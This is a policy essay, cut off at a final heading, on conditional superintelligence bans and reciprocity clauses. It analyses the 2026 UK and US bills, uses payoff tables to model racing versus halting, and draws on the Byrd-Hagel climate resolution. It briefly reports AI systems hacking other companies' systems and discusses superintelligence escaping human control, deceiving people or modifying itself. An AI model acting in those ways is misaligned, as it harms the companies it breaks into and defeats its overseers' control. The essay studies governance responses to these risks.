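# Reciprocity clauses and conditional entry into force in national laws to halt superintelligence

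## What a conditional ban is and what current bills say

A conditional ban is a national ban whose legal force depends on what other states do. A legislature passes the full prohibition, including penalties, but specifies that it will start only once certain foreign governments have prohibited the same thing, or that it will end if they have not done so by a given date. The provision that sets this condition is called a reciprocity clause. Tariff and tax statutes have long included such clauses. They now matter for artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people in all areas or that no government could control. In September 2026, lawmakers introduced bills to ban it in both the UK Parliament and the US Congress, and a country that passes such a bill may be the only one to stop developing it.

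### What the bills ban, and why a state may fear stopping alone

There is no agreed definition of superintelligence, and the two bills define it differently. The British one, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, comes from ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns against what it calls the extinction risk from such systems. Clause 3 bases its definition on danger to the state, regardless of how intelligent the system is. It covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to subvert, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

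Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which they issued before the text, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The text they then introduced seems to set the bar somewhat higher. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats people in most domains or tasks. Under either wording, a system that did most office work better than people but posed no threat to the British state would be illegal in the US and legal in Britain.

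The sponsors' case is about control. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reported that the Labour MP Alex Sobel, introducing the bill in the Commons, said no company, government or individual knows how to keep a superintelligent system under human control. He likened one built in Britain to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The American sponsors pointed to the events of the summer. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release of 3 September, Bernie Sanders's Senate office cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. The office also notes that each company had promised to halt or pause if its models outran its safeguards, and complains that none had taken meaningful steps to back up the promise.

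Support for a ban on superintelligence is harder to win if other countries don't adopt one. A country that stopped alone would give up whatever science, industry and military strength the technology would have brought, and a superintelligence that escaped control elsewhere would still threaten it. President Trump described superintelligence as a contest with China when he spoke at the UN General Assembly in September, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". British ministers have put it more mildly. In a February Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), Lord Leong promised that the government would legislate where necessary while keeping the country globally competitive. Even company heads who would like to slow down make it a condition that others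 do too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to that effect.

How far the fear applies depends on where one thinks the danger is. A British ban would reduce the danger Sobel describes, a rogue power in British data centres, even if every other country carried on, but it would not reduce the danger from a superintelligence built in California or Shenzhen. Sobel's allies clearly have both dangers in mind, since ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic prohibition as a first step toward an international agreement.

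### Four ways to draft the ban

Enactment completes the law-making process, but the law may not yet bind anyone. In the UK, a bill is enacted at Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval; in the US, this usually happens when the president signs it. Commencement is the moment the law starts to bind, which for a treaty is called entry into force. The gap between enactment and commencement is normally a few months, during which officials write rules and companies prepare. A conditional ban can instead be enacted but commence only after a particular event happens abroad.

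A conditional ban depends on an event called the trigger. A usable trigger needs named states whose action it requires, an equivalence standard that a foreign law must meet to count, and a certifier, the person or body that formally declares whether these conditions have been met. The sample clauses below are minimal illustrations. They use the United States and China as the named states and a British minister as the certifier, and section 1 in each is the prohibition.

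**A ban that waits for others.**

> Section 1 comes into force on the day after the Secretary of State certifies that the United States and China each have in force a law equivalent to it.

Building a superintelligence remains legal in Britain until the minister certifies that the condition has been met, so the country does not risk stopping alone. If either named state never acts, the ban never takes effect. Drafters can avoid an indefinite wait by adding a long-stop date, when the law starts or expires even if its trigger has not been met.

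**A ban that lapses if others do not follow.**

> Section 1 comes into force on the day this Act is passed and expires two years later unless the Secretary of State has by then certified that the United States and China each have an equivalent law in force.

A country with a two-year lapsing ban stops developing superintelligence alone for at most two years, and other countries know in advance when the ban will end if they don't join. A suspension clause is similar, but it lifts a ban when another state breaks its own, so it addresses cheating rather than failure to join.

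**A ban replaced by a treaty.**

> Section 1 ceases to have effect on the day on which a treaty prohibiting artificial superintelligence enters into force for the United Kingdom.

The British ban applies from the start and stays in force for as long as other states sign no agreement. If they do sign one, superintelligence remains prohibited in Britain, but under the shared agreement instead of a British statute alone. This replacement clause makes the ban conditional only in the limited sense that its end depends on other states. It does not protect a state that fears being the only one with a ban.

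**An unconditional ban with a duty to negotiate.**

> Section 1 comes into force three months after this Act is passed, and the Secretary of State must seek an international agreement prohibiting artificial superintelligence worldwide.

This kind of clause requires the minister to seek other countries' participation, but the ban applies whatever those countries do. Strictly, this is not a conditional ban, but it is the design legislators have chosen.

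### The UK bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill of their own (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had written the draft with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The clause numbers below come from the draft ControlAI published. The text before the House could differ in places, though the definition Pinsent Masons gave when reporting the bill's introduction matches the draft almost word for word.

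Clause 7 would make it a crime to intentionally develop a superintelligence or to recklessly disregard the risk of developing one. Clause 9 would also make it a crime to deploy or operate one. An individual could face up to life in prison, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Clause 11 binds the Crown, so the prohibition would cover state laboratories as well as private ones. This is a large concession for a government worried about rivals, because the draft would not allow it to run a secret military programme as a hedge.

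The draft also covers what it calls precursors to superintelligence. These include computing capacity, which large suppliers would have to track and report, and dangerous skills, such as the ability to hack into networks or manipulate people without human direction. They also include "accelerants", and the only one the draft names is the automation of AI research. Deliberately engaging in an accelerant would be an offence under clause 14, with the same penalties as building superintelligence.

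Under clause 40 the Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, regardless of what other countries do. But the ban might not all take effect on that day. The clause 7 offence is fully defined in the text, while the precursor provisions depend on regulations. Under clauses 5 and 6 a skill or an accelerant counts only if it is "of a description specified in regulations made by the Secretary of State". The minister must make those regulations, but the draft sets no deadline for them, although it gives the minister six months from Royal Assent to create protections for whistle-blowers, a self-reporting scheme and emergency plans. A reluctant government could therefore leave clause 14 without effect for years without repealing it. Any step that a statute leaves to a minister can delay the law in this way, so it works as a condition even if the drafter did not think of it as one.

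The international provisions are in Part 5. Clause 32 obliges the minister to "seek to secure" an agreement whose principal purpose is a worldwide prohibition. The agreement should include inspection and enforcement, a way for latecomers to join, and measures that parties can take to induce outsiders to join. Clause 33 requires at least one ministerial-level international meeting in each half of the year. It also requires engagement with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and with any other governments the minister thinks appropriate. China, the state most often cited as the reason not to stop, is not named. An annual report to Parliament would list the steps taken, and the first would also have to set out the government's negotiating objectives.

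These provisions require only an attempt to negotiate a treaty. The ban stands if the talks fail, and even a successful treaty would not replace it, because the draft has no clause for that. Clause 38 limits the offences to activities in the United Kingdom, so a person acting wholly abroad commits none. That leaves a treaty as the draft's main way of reaching foreign development. The drafters evidently did not expect one soon, since Clause 34 requires plans for the case in which somebody builds a superintelligence outside the United Kingdom.

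### The US bill

The American bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and temporarily pause work on less extreme systems. According to Stan, the pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that firms would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release. It also reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death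 penalty", which their summary doesn't define but which ordinarily means forced dissolution.

Neither the sponsors' summary nor the press coverage gives a separate effective date for the permanent ban. An American statute that names no date takes effect on the day it is enacted, so the ban and the pause would most likely begin together, without the three-month delay in the British draft.

The Sanders and Casar bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world. Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. The United States could use export controls even against a country that had not joined any agreement, an option the British draft lacks.

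The pause has a domestic trigger: it ends once the department opens and the rules come out. Sanders had used the same device before. His AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) on 25 March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Its only rule concerning other countries makes what the United States may export depend on the laws of the receiving country. That is the closest any of these bills comes to reciprocity, but it applies to trade, and the moratorium itself does not depend on what other countries do.

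### Whether any bill contains a reciprocity clause

As of early December 2026, no national bill on superintelligence is publicly known to contain a true reciprocity clause. None of the 42 clauses of the British draft makes the start, suspension or end of the ban depend on another state's conduct. The US bill also appears to have no such condition, though the evidence is a little less direct because it comes from the sponsors' summary and reports of the text. On the day of the launch, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. That objection would make little sense if the bill already had such a condition.

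The finding is less certain for the rest of the world. Pinsent Masons notes that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, and a draft in a smaller parliament could have gone unnoticed. Still, the two bills that have drawn the most attention both leave other countries to diplomacy after the ban becomes law.

### What stands between the bills and enactment

The main obstacle to the British bill is the government. On the day Sobel introduced it, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks. A month later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers,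 wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September to ask him to support the bill. Sobel also says he is one of more than 125 parliamentarians who back ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. But very few private members' bills become law without government help, because parliamentary time is scarce.

The bill still has nearly all of its stages to complete. Its second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles, was due on 13 November, but it seems that no such debate took place. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate due the next day, led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. A bill can pass second reading without debate if no MP objects, but that is improbable when the government opposes it. After second reading, Sobel's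 bill would go through committee, report and third reading in the Commons and then start again in the Lords, following the stages listed for another Ten Minute Rule bill of the same week (UK Parliament, *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill*, 2026). If it has not finished by the end of the 2026–27 session, it falls, and a sponsor would have to begin again.

Burnham has not rejected the international half of the proposal. He has called the UK "uniquely positioned" to broker cooperation on AI, and the country takes the presidency of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, in 2027. The letter of 11 September asked him to use the presidency to pursue a treaty. His government may therefore be willing to negotiate as clause 32 would require while refusing the ban that clause 7 would impose. That would leave room for a law that binds the UK only when other countries are bound.

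The American bill is further from enactment. It had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules. If both chambers passed it, it would go to a president who opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and overriding his veto would take two thirds of each chamber. The bill will expire if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

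## Deciding what a condition would achieve

Before choosing which states to name, a drafter has to decide whether the ban should depend on other countries. A condition protects a country from halting alone, and it may give a rival a reason to halt as well. But it also delays the ban, perhaps forever, and a government that does not want to halt can use the condition as an excuse. Whether to include one depends mostly on what superintelligence would do to the country that builds it.

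### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries can each pass no law, a conditional ban or an unconditional ban, and a country with no ban in force races to build superintelligence. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both halt, 1 if both race and 0 if it halts alone. The scores are illustrative, and only their order affects the result. If racing and halting were the only options, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A country that races scores 4 rather than 3 if its rival halts, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 1, although both would rather halt and get 3.

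The conditional ban adds an option, a ban that starts only if the other country has also passed a ban, whether conditional or unconditional. Two conditional bans can each prevent the other from starting, but we assume that the drafters have avoided this. Each cell shows the score of the country choosing the row.

| | Rival has no law | Rival has a conditional ban | Rival has an unconditional ban |
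|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Conditional ban | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unconditional ban | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the bottom two rows, the conditional and unconditional bans both score 3 if the rival passes a ban of either kind. If the rival passes no law, the conditional ban scores 1 and the unconditional ban scores 0. Game theorists call the unconditional ban weakly dominated here, meaning that another option never does worse and sometimes does better. A country that cares only about these scores has no reason to choose the unconditional ban.

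Having no law is harder to rule out, because it scores 4 against the conditional ban's 3 in the one case where the rival has halted unconditionally. But the rival can make the same calculation and will not halt unconditionally. Without the last column, having no law scores 1 and 1, while the conditional ban scores 1 and 3. Having no law is therefore weakly dominated too, which leaves only the conditional ban.

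That reasoning does not guarantee that both countries will pass a conditional ban. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone, and if each country settles on a single option, this game has two. In one, both countries have conditional bans, and each scores 3 but would fall to 1 by repealing its own. In the other, neither has a law, and each scores 1 and would still score 1 if it alone passed a conditional ban. If passing the law has any drawback, such as taking up a few weeks of parliamentary time, doing nothing is strictly better for a country that expects its rival to do nothing.

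Legislatures act in public and usually one after another, so a rival can usually see the first country's law before choosing its own. If that law is a conditional ban, the rival chooses from the middle column, where joining scores 3 and staying out scores 1. If the ban is unconditional, the rival chooses from the last column, where its best reply is to race alone for 4. This difference is the main argument for a condition. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise suggest that a credible promise to cooperate if the other side does would be enough to bring that side in.

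Several such laws can together have the effect of a treaty. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) proposed this for emissions in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*. In their example, country A passes a bill offering one gigatonne of carbon cuts for every two made worldwide, up to ten a year. Countries B, C and D each pass a bill offering eight if the world total reaches thirty. The offers add up to 34, so every condition is met and all four countries are bound without signing a treaty. Heitzig and colleagues also expect legislators to find conditional action easier to defend at home than unconditional action. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives an American example, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states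 have promised the same.

### If superintelligence harms its builder

Now suppose that a country that races always builds superintelligence, and that if anyone builds it, everyone scores −10, including the builder. If both countries halt, each still scores 3.

| | Rival has no law | Rival has a conditional ban | Rival has an unconditional ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Conditional ban | −10 | 3 | 3 |
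| Unconditional ban | −10 | 3 | 3 |

The two bans now do equally well in every column. Halting alone is no worse than racing, because the same disaster follows either way, so a condition has nothing to protect against. It only adds delay, during which somebody might finish a superintelligence.

Many supporters of a ban see it roughly this way. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a country that understood the technology would have no incentive to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a treaty. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control. He wants Britain to prohibit it at home first and then build a coalition.

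Opponents of a unilateral ban think that whoever builds superintelligence might well keep control of it and gain a great deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who warned that such a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a superintelligence roadmap backed by more than $53 billion. Even a government that believes in the danger might reject a unilateral ban. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, with results just as bad. A government concerned only with national survival would then build it. A condition is meant to stop China as well, which would remove both risks.

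*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts hold a view in between, putting the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of disaster is 10% if both countries race and 5% if only one does, and that the other scores from the first game stay the same. If disaster scores −10, halting alone scores −0.5 on average and racing together −0.1, so a country should still want the condition. If disaster scores −100, halting alone scores −5 on average and racing together −9.1, so the country should ban superintelligence whatever its rival does.

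This result depends on the assumption that one country's halt halves the danger. If the chance of disaster stays at 10% even with a single racer, halting alone is always worse than racing, however terrible the disaster, and the condition is again worth having. There are arguments for and against the assumption. Miles Brundage, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), holds that rivalry drives companies and states to cut corners on safety, so a country that left the race might allow the others to slow down. But companies might move the work abroad.

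More elaborate models depend on the same assumption. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to pause or race, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. If the harm is below about 1.6, a country should race even if its rival pauses. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, it should pause only if its rival does, and above 8.9 it should pause regardless. If winning brings a smaller advantage (0.7 instead of 1), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

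Those upper thresholds probably make a lone ban look better than it is, because in this model a country that pauses against a racing rival lowers the overall risk only through its own chance, about 18%, of still reaching superintelligence first, safely. A country that really banned the technology would have no such chance. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race to AI that can replace people in most economic and military tasks, and assumes that one country's acceleration is enough to bring the whole shared cost. A country in that model therefore always wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. It also accelerates against a cautious rival if the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the value of coming first instead of second, exceeds the shared cost. For example, if accelerating raises its chance of winning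 from 50% to 80% and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, it accelerates if the cost is below 3.

The zero for halting alone may be too low for some countries. In the same volume as Brundage, James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, so even a state far ahead economically and militarily could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, Britain, China and the United States have less to fear from halting alone than countries without nuclear weapons. If the zero in the first table were 1.5, the unconditional ban would do at least as well as the conditional one in every column. But governments act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that fear of a rival's breakthrough could prompt an attack even if the breakthrough was never possible.

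A condition can be useful even to a country that believes superintelligence would destroy its builder, provided that its rivals do not yet agree. If a rival still believes the scores in the first table, an unconditional ban would leave it free to race alone for what it thinks is a score of 4. Under a conditional ban, the rival would expect 3 for joining and 1 for staying out, so it should join. This works only if the rival believes the first country would otherwise race, which would be odd for a government certain of disaster. It is more plausible where private companies are already racing and would continue without a law.

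### Superintelligence and its inputs

What a condition would achieve can differ from one part of a bill to another. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour set out the position of ControlAI, the group behind the British bill. They support unilateral bans on superintelligence because an uncontrollable system threatens the state that hosts it. But the inputs they call precursors, such as computing power and today's AI systems, also serve armies, laboratories and software companies, so a country that gave them up alone would lose strength it could use elsewhere. They call a purely American ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament" and recommend international agreements whose provisions take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined.

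In terms of the game, they apply the second table to superintelligence and the first table to its inputs. A drafter who agreed could prohibit superintelligence from the first day and make the limits on computing power conditional. ControlAI's own British draft is less neatly divided. Its duty to report computing power places little burden on a country. Its offence of automating AI research also has no condition about other countries, but once in effect it would be a real sacrifice for a country that hoped to stay competitive.

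The split has a practical weakness, because a ban on superintelligence is hard to enforce if its inputs remain unrestricted. As Leahy and Alfour themselves note, better algorithms let existing data centres run ever more powerful systems. They give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train and whose equivalent now costs about $73. Some monitoring probably has to start at the same time as the outright ban for the ban to be enforceable.

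### Why a speech may not be enough

A government could announce that it will halt if others do, without passing a law. Whether others should believe it depends on whether the announcement is a credible commitment, a promise others can rely on because the government could not break it or would be worse off if it did. The idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), reprinted as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), held that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

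Schelling gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling describes a commitment as a way to leave the other side with the last clear chance to decide the outcome. A conditional ban also does this, as long as it takes effect automatically once the rival has acted.

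A speech on its own is usually cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make just as easily without meaning it. It can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message, and shows that in equilibrium the sender reveals only the broad range in which the truth lies. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if the two sides want the same thing, but the message carries no information if their interests are directly opposed.

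If both governments were convinced that superintelligence would destroy its builder, each would want the other to know that it meant to halt, and a speech might be enough. Under the scores in the first table, every government would want its rival to halt, whatever it planned to do itself. Governments willing to halt and those unwilling to would then make the same speech, so the rival would learn little from it.

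A costly signal is more persuasive because a government that didn't mean it would be reluctant to send it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, divided such signals into two types. A leader who sinks costs incurs them at the start, for instance by mobilising troops. A leader who ties hands faces them only for breaking the commitment, usually because voters at home punish the retreat. Leaders in his model never bluff with either type, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. A conditional ban that has not yet started sinks few costs, so it works as a signal mainly by tying the government's hands, and it does that only if the trigger might really be met.

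### When an insincere state would pass the law

Suppose a government wants to keep building superintelligence but would like to seem willing to stop. Let B be what it gains from seeming willing, such as goodwill abroad or votes at home, V what it would lose if both countries halted, and p the chance that the trigger will be met. If it passes a conditional ban, it gains B for certain and loses V with probability p, so on average it gains B − pV. It will therefore pass the law whenever p is below B/V.

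With illustrative values of B = 1 and V = 20, the limit is 5%. If the trigger has a 3% chance of being met, the insincere government expects to gain 0.4 and passes the law. At 10%, it expects to lose 1 and does not pass it. So a conditional ban shows sincerity only if the condition has a fair chance of being met. If nobody expects that, passing the law is no better evidence of sincerity than a statement of support. Some still suspect that the US Senate's 1997 Byrd-Hagel resolution on climate treaties set such a condition. Observers can also estimate the chance, so the benefit of appearing willing should shrink once they notice that the trigger is unlikely to be met.

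The test also assumes that the government cannot repeal the law once the trigger is met. Suppose it can, but doing so causes it political damage of R. It would then lose V or R, whichever is smaller. If R is 2 in the example above, the limit rises from 5% to 50%, and even a 50% chance of the trigger being met would barely deter a bluff. If repeal does the government no political harm, an insincere government will always pass the law.

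### What makes a law harder to undo than a speech

A law is an imperfect commitment because the legislature that passed it can repeal it. In the UK, a government with a solid majority in the Commons may be able to repeal an Act within a single session. In the United States, repeal needs both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature. Schelling recognised that such commitments vary in strength. In his account, Congress strengthens a president's hand in negotiations by fixing the American position in law, but only if it evidently won't reconvene in time to change it. The buyer's bet has a similar weakness, because the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer.

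Still, repealing a statute takes months of public votes, which gives the rival warning and a chance to respond, while a minister can abandon a pledge made in a speech in an afternoon. Heitzig and colleagues also expect that citizens or campaign groups in many countries could ask the highest courts to make a government comply with its own conditional law, which they could not do with a ministerial statement. A waiting ban is a weaker signal than a ban in force because it causes few losses that repeal can't undo, such as closed projects and lost staff. A drafter who wants a stronger signal could therefore start some duties at enactment, such as hiring inspectors or collecting reports on computing power.

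If each ban lasts only while the other does, a country that repeals its own also frees its rival to race. It gets the payoff of 4 for racing alone only until the rival's ban lifts, and then both return to 1. Abraham and colleagues find that the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds. But their game ends when somebody succeeds, so the threat is weaker if success is likely to come soon. A country that could finish building superintelligence before its rival restarted would have little to fear from retaliation.

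Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment can outweigh a threat to a state's survival. But they argue that if both sides would rather halt together than race alone, each only needs enough confidence that the other will keep its word. How much confidence is enough depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% whether one country races or both do, and the other scores are the same as in the first table. If disaster scores −10, a country does better by keeping its ban only if it is at least about 69% sure that its rival will do the same. If disaster scores −100, it needs to be only 9% sure. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why a repealable law can be enough when both governments take the danger seriously, and is much less reliable when they do not.

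It is doubtful that governments will accept even that much constraint. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) disputes Schelling's account of the Cold War and argues that states avoid tying their hands because they want a way out of the wrong war. If lawmakers think the same way about AI, they will look for exits in any ban. A condition provides one, which probably makes a conditional ban easier to pass than an unconditional one, and the rival can read it in advance. But if the legislature also gave ministers a general power to refuse certification, the government would have a second exit that the rival could not predict.

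## Telling a conditional offer from a refusal

A government that promises to act if others do may be making an offer, or it may be refusing in cooperative language. Observers often can't tell which from the wording alone. In 1997, senators who wanted a climate treaty with more members and senators who wanted no treaty at all both voted for the US Senate's Byrd-Hagel resolution. A government gives up little by making a promise whose condition is unlikely to be met, so observers have to look at the condition's context and at what its supporters do later.

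### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change set voluntary emissions goals, and most countries missed them. In Berlin in 1995 its members agreed to negotiate binding limits for developed countries only. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, exempted 129 developing countries, including China, India and Mexico, from new commitments. Negotiators were due to finish in Kyoto in December 1997.

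Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, objected to the exemption. Their U.S. Senate resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), set two conditions for signing any climate agreement, at Kyoto or later. An agreement that bound developed countries also had to contain "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions" for developing countries "within the same compliance period", and no agreement could cause "serious harm to the economy of the United States". The Senate also wanted a detailed account of the costs before voting on any treaty.

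The Senate adopted the resolution by 95 votes to 0 on 25 July 1997. It had no legal force, since it expressed only the "sense of the Senate". But a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, so President Clinton had good reason to take it seriously.

Only the first condition depends on other countries. A senator could have invoked the second against a treaty even if China and India had both signed it. The resolution set no threshold for "serious harm" and did not say who would judge it.

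### What the senators wanted

The speeches in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) show how far the supporters disagreed. Hagel thought science had not established that there was a problem, so he doubted that the world needed a treaty, and a Chinese signature would not have removed that doubt. He also opposed emissions trading, which lets countries buy cuts where they are cheapest, and any UN body that could inspect and penalise American companies. But without some form of inspection, it would have been hard to know whether China was complying.

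Pat Roberts of Kansas went further. He said the resolution put the Senate on record against any legally binding UN greenhouse treaty, and he did not mention developing countries.

Byrd wanted a treaty. He believed human activity was probably warming the planet and that governments should act at once. He was willing to let China and Mexico start with "relatively modest" commitments instead of matching American cuts, and tighten them over five, seven or ten years, as long as the commitments were binding from the start.

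Even the senators who voted for the condition had not settled what would satisfy it. John Kerry of Massachusetts, who had not sponsored the resolution, voted for it after talks with Byrd's staff. He said they had agreed that "the same compliance period" would allow a poor country several more years if it was making progress in good faith. He also warned that among the sponsors "there are some who do not want any treaty".

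### The case for the condition

The resolution was based on a real worry that if only some countries limit emissions, factories can move to countries that don't, an effect known as carbon leakage. Hagel quoted a draft study for the US Department of Energy on six industries, including steel, cement and chemicals. It concluded that limits on participating countries would mostly shift output, jobs and emissions to other countries, without significantly reducing total emissions. Byrd pointed out that China was forecast to burn 42% of the world's coal by 2015, against 16% for the United States.

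China's emissions grew faster than the senators feared. Hagel expected China to become the largest emitter by 2015, but it overtook the United States around 2006. A treaty that permanently exempted China could not have controlled the problem, so it was reasonable to ask China to participate. The senators' position was weaker on timing, because developing countries had contributed much less to past emissions and were far poorer. The Berlin Mandate reflected their view that rich countries should go first. Byrd answered that the time for "pointing fingers" had passed.

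The economic condition is harder to defend. The speakers and the articles they put in the record cited job losses of 250,000, of 600,000 a year, and of 1.25 to 1.5 million. The Clinton administration had just abandoned its own attempt to model the effects. The estimates varied so much that a senator could find "serious harm" in almost any treaty.

### From an unsubmitted signature to a rejection

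The Kyoto Protocol, agreed on 11 December 1997, bound only developed countries. The United States signed it on 12 November 1998, but Gore (1998) stressed in *Statement by Vice President Gore on the United States' Signing* that signing created no obligations. The administration would not send the treaty to the Senate without the "meaningful participation of key developing countries". This test was looser than the Senate's, which required a schedule and a common compliance period.

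Some countries moved towards it. Lobe (1998) reported for the Inter Press Service that Argentina and Kazakhstan had pledged to curb their emissions, and that American officials hoped others would follow. But China and India had made no such pledge, and Clinton left office without submitting the treaty.

His successor, George W. Bush, used the Senate vote to justify rejecting the protocol. In a letter to Hagel, Roberts and two other senators on 13 March 2001 (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President*, 2001), Bush objected that Kyoto exempted 80% of the world and would harm the US economy. He took the 95-0 vote as proof of a "clear consensus" that the protocol was unfair and ineffective. But the senators had voted more than four months before the protocol existed, and some of them had voted in the hope of improving it.

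In the same letter, Bush ruled out mandatory limits on carbon dioxide from American power plants. His reasons were electricity prices, an energy shortage and incomplete science, none of which depended on what China did. On 28 March he announced that the United States would not implement Kyoto, according to *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* (Coon, 2001).

The two sponsors then took different positions. Hagel (2001), in *Energy and Climate Change Policy*, said that Bush had "merely stated the obvious" in declaring the treaty dead, and proposed returning to the 1992 convention. Byrd (2001), in *U.S. Participation in Global Climate Change Response*, kept the condition but urged Bush to rejoin the talks before the next round that October. He argued that no country but the United States could raise the question of developing countries with any chance of success. A senator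 who wants a condition met has a reason to keep his country in the talks, so Byrd's support for the condition looks sincere.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 was a second test of the condition. It came closer to what Byrd had asked for because it requires an emissions pledge from every member, rich or poor, although the targets are not legally binding. Biniaz, in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, notes that the resolution also covered later agreements and had influenced three administrations. But it apparently played no part when the Trump administration and the Senate considered whether to stay in Paris. Supporters who had meant it as a real condition should have wanted to know whether Paris met it. Its absence may have more innocent explanations, such as that twenty years had passed and that President Obama never submitted Paris to the Senate.

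### Conditional offers with a minimum

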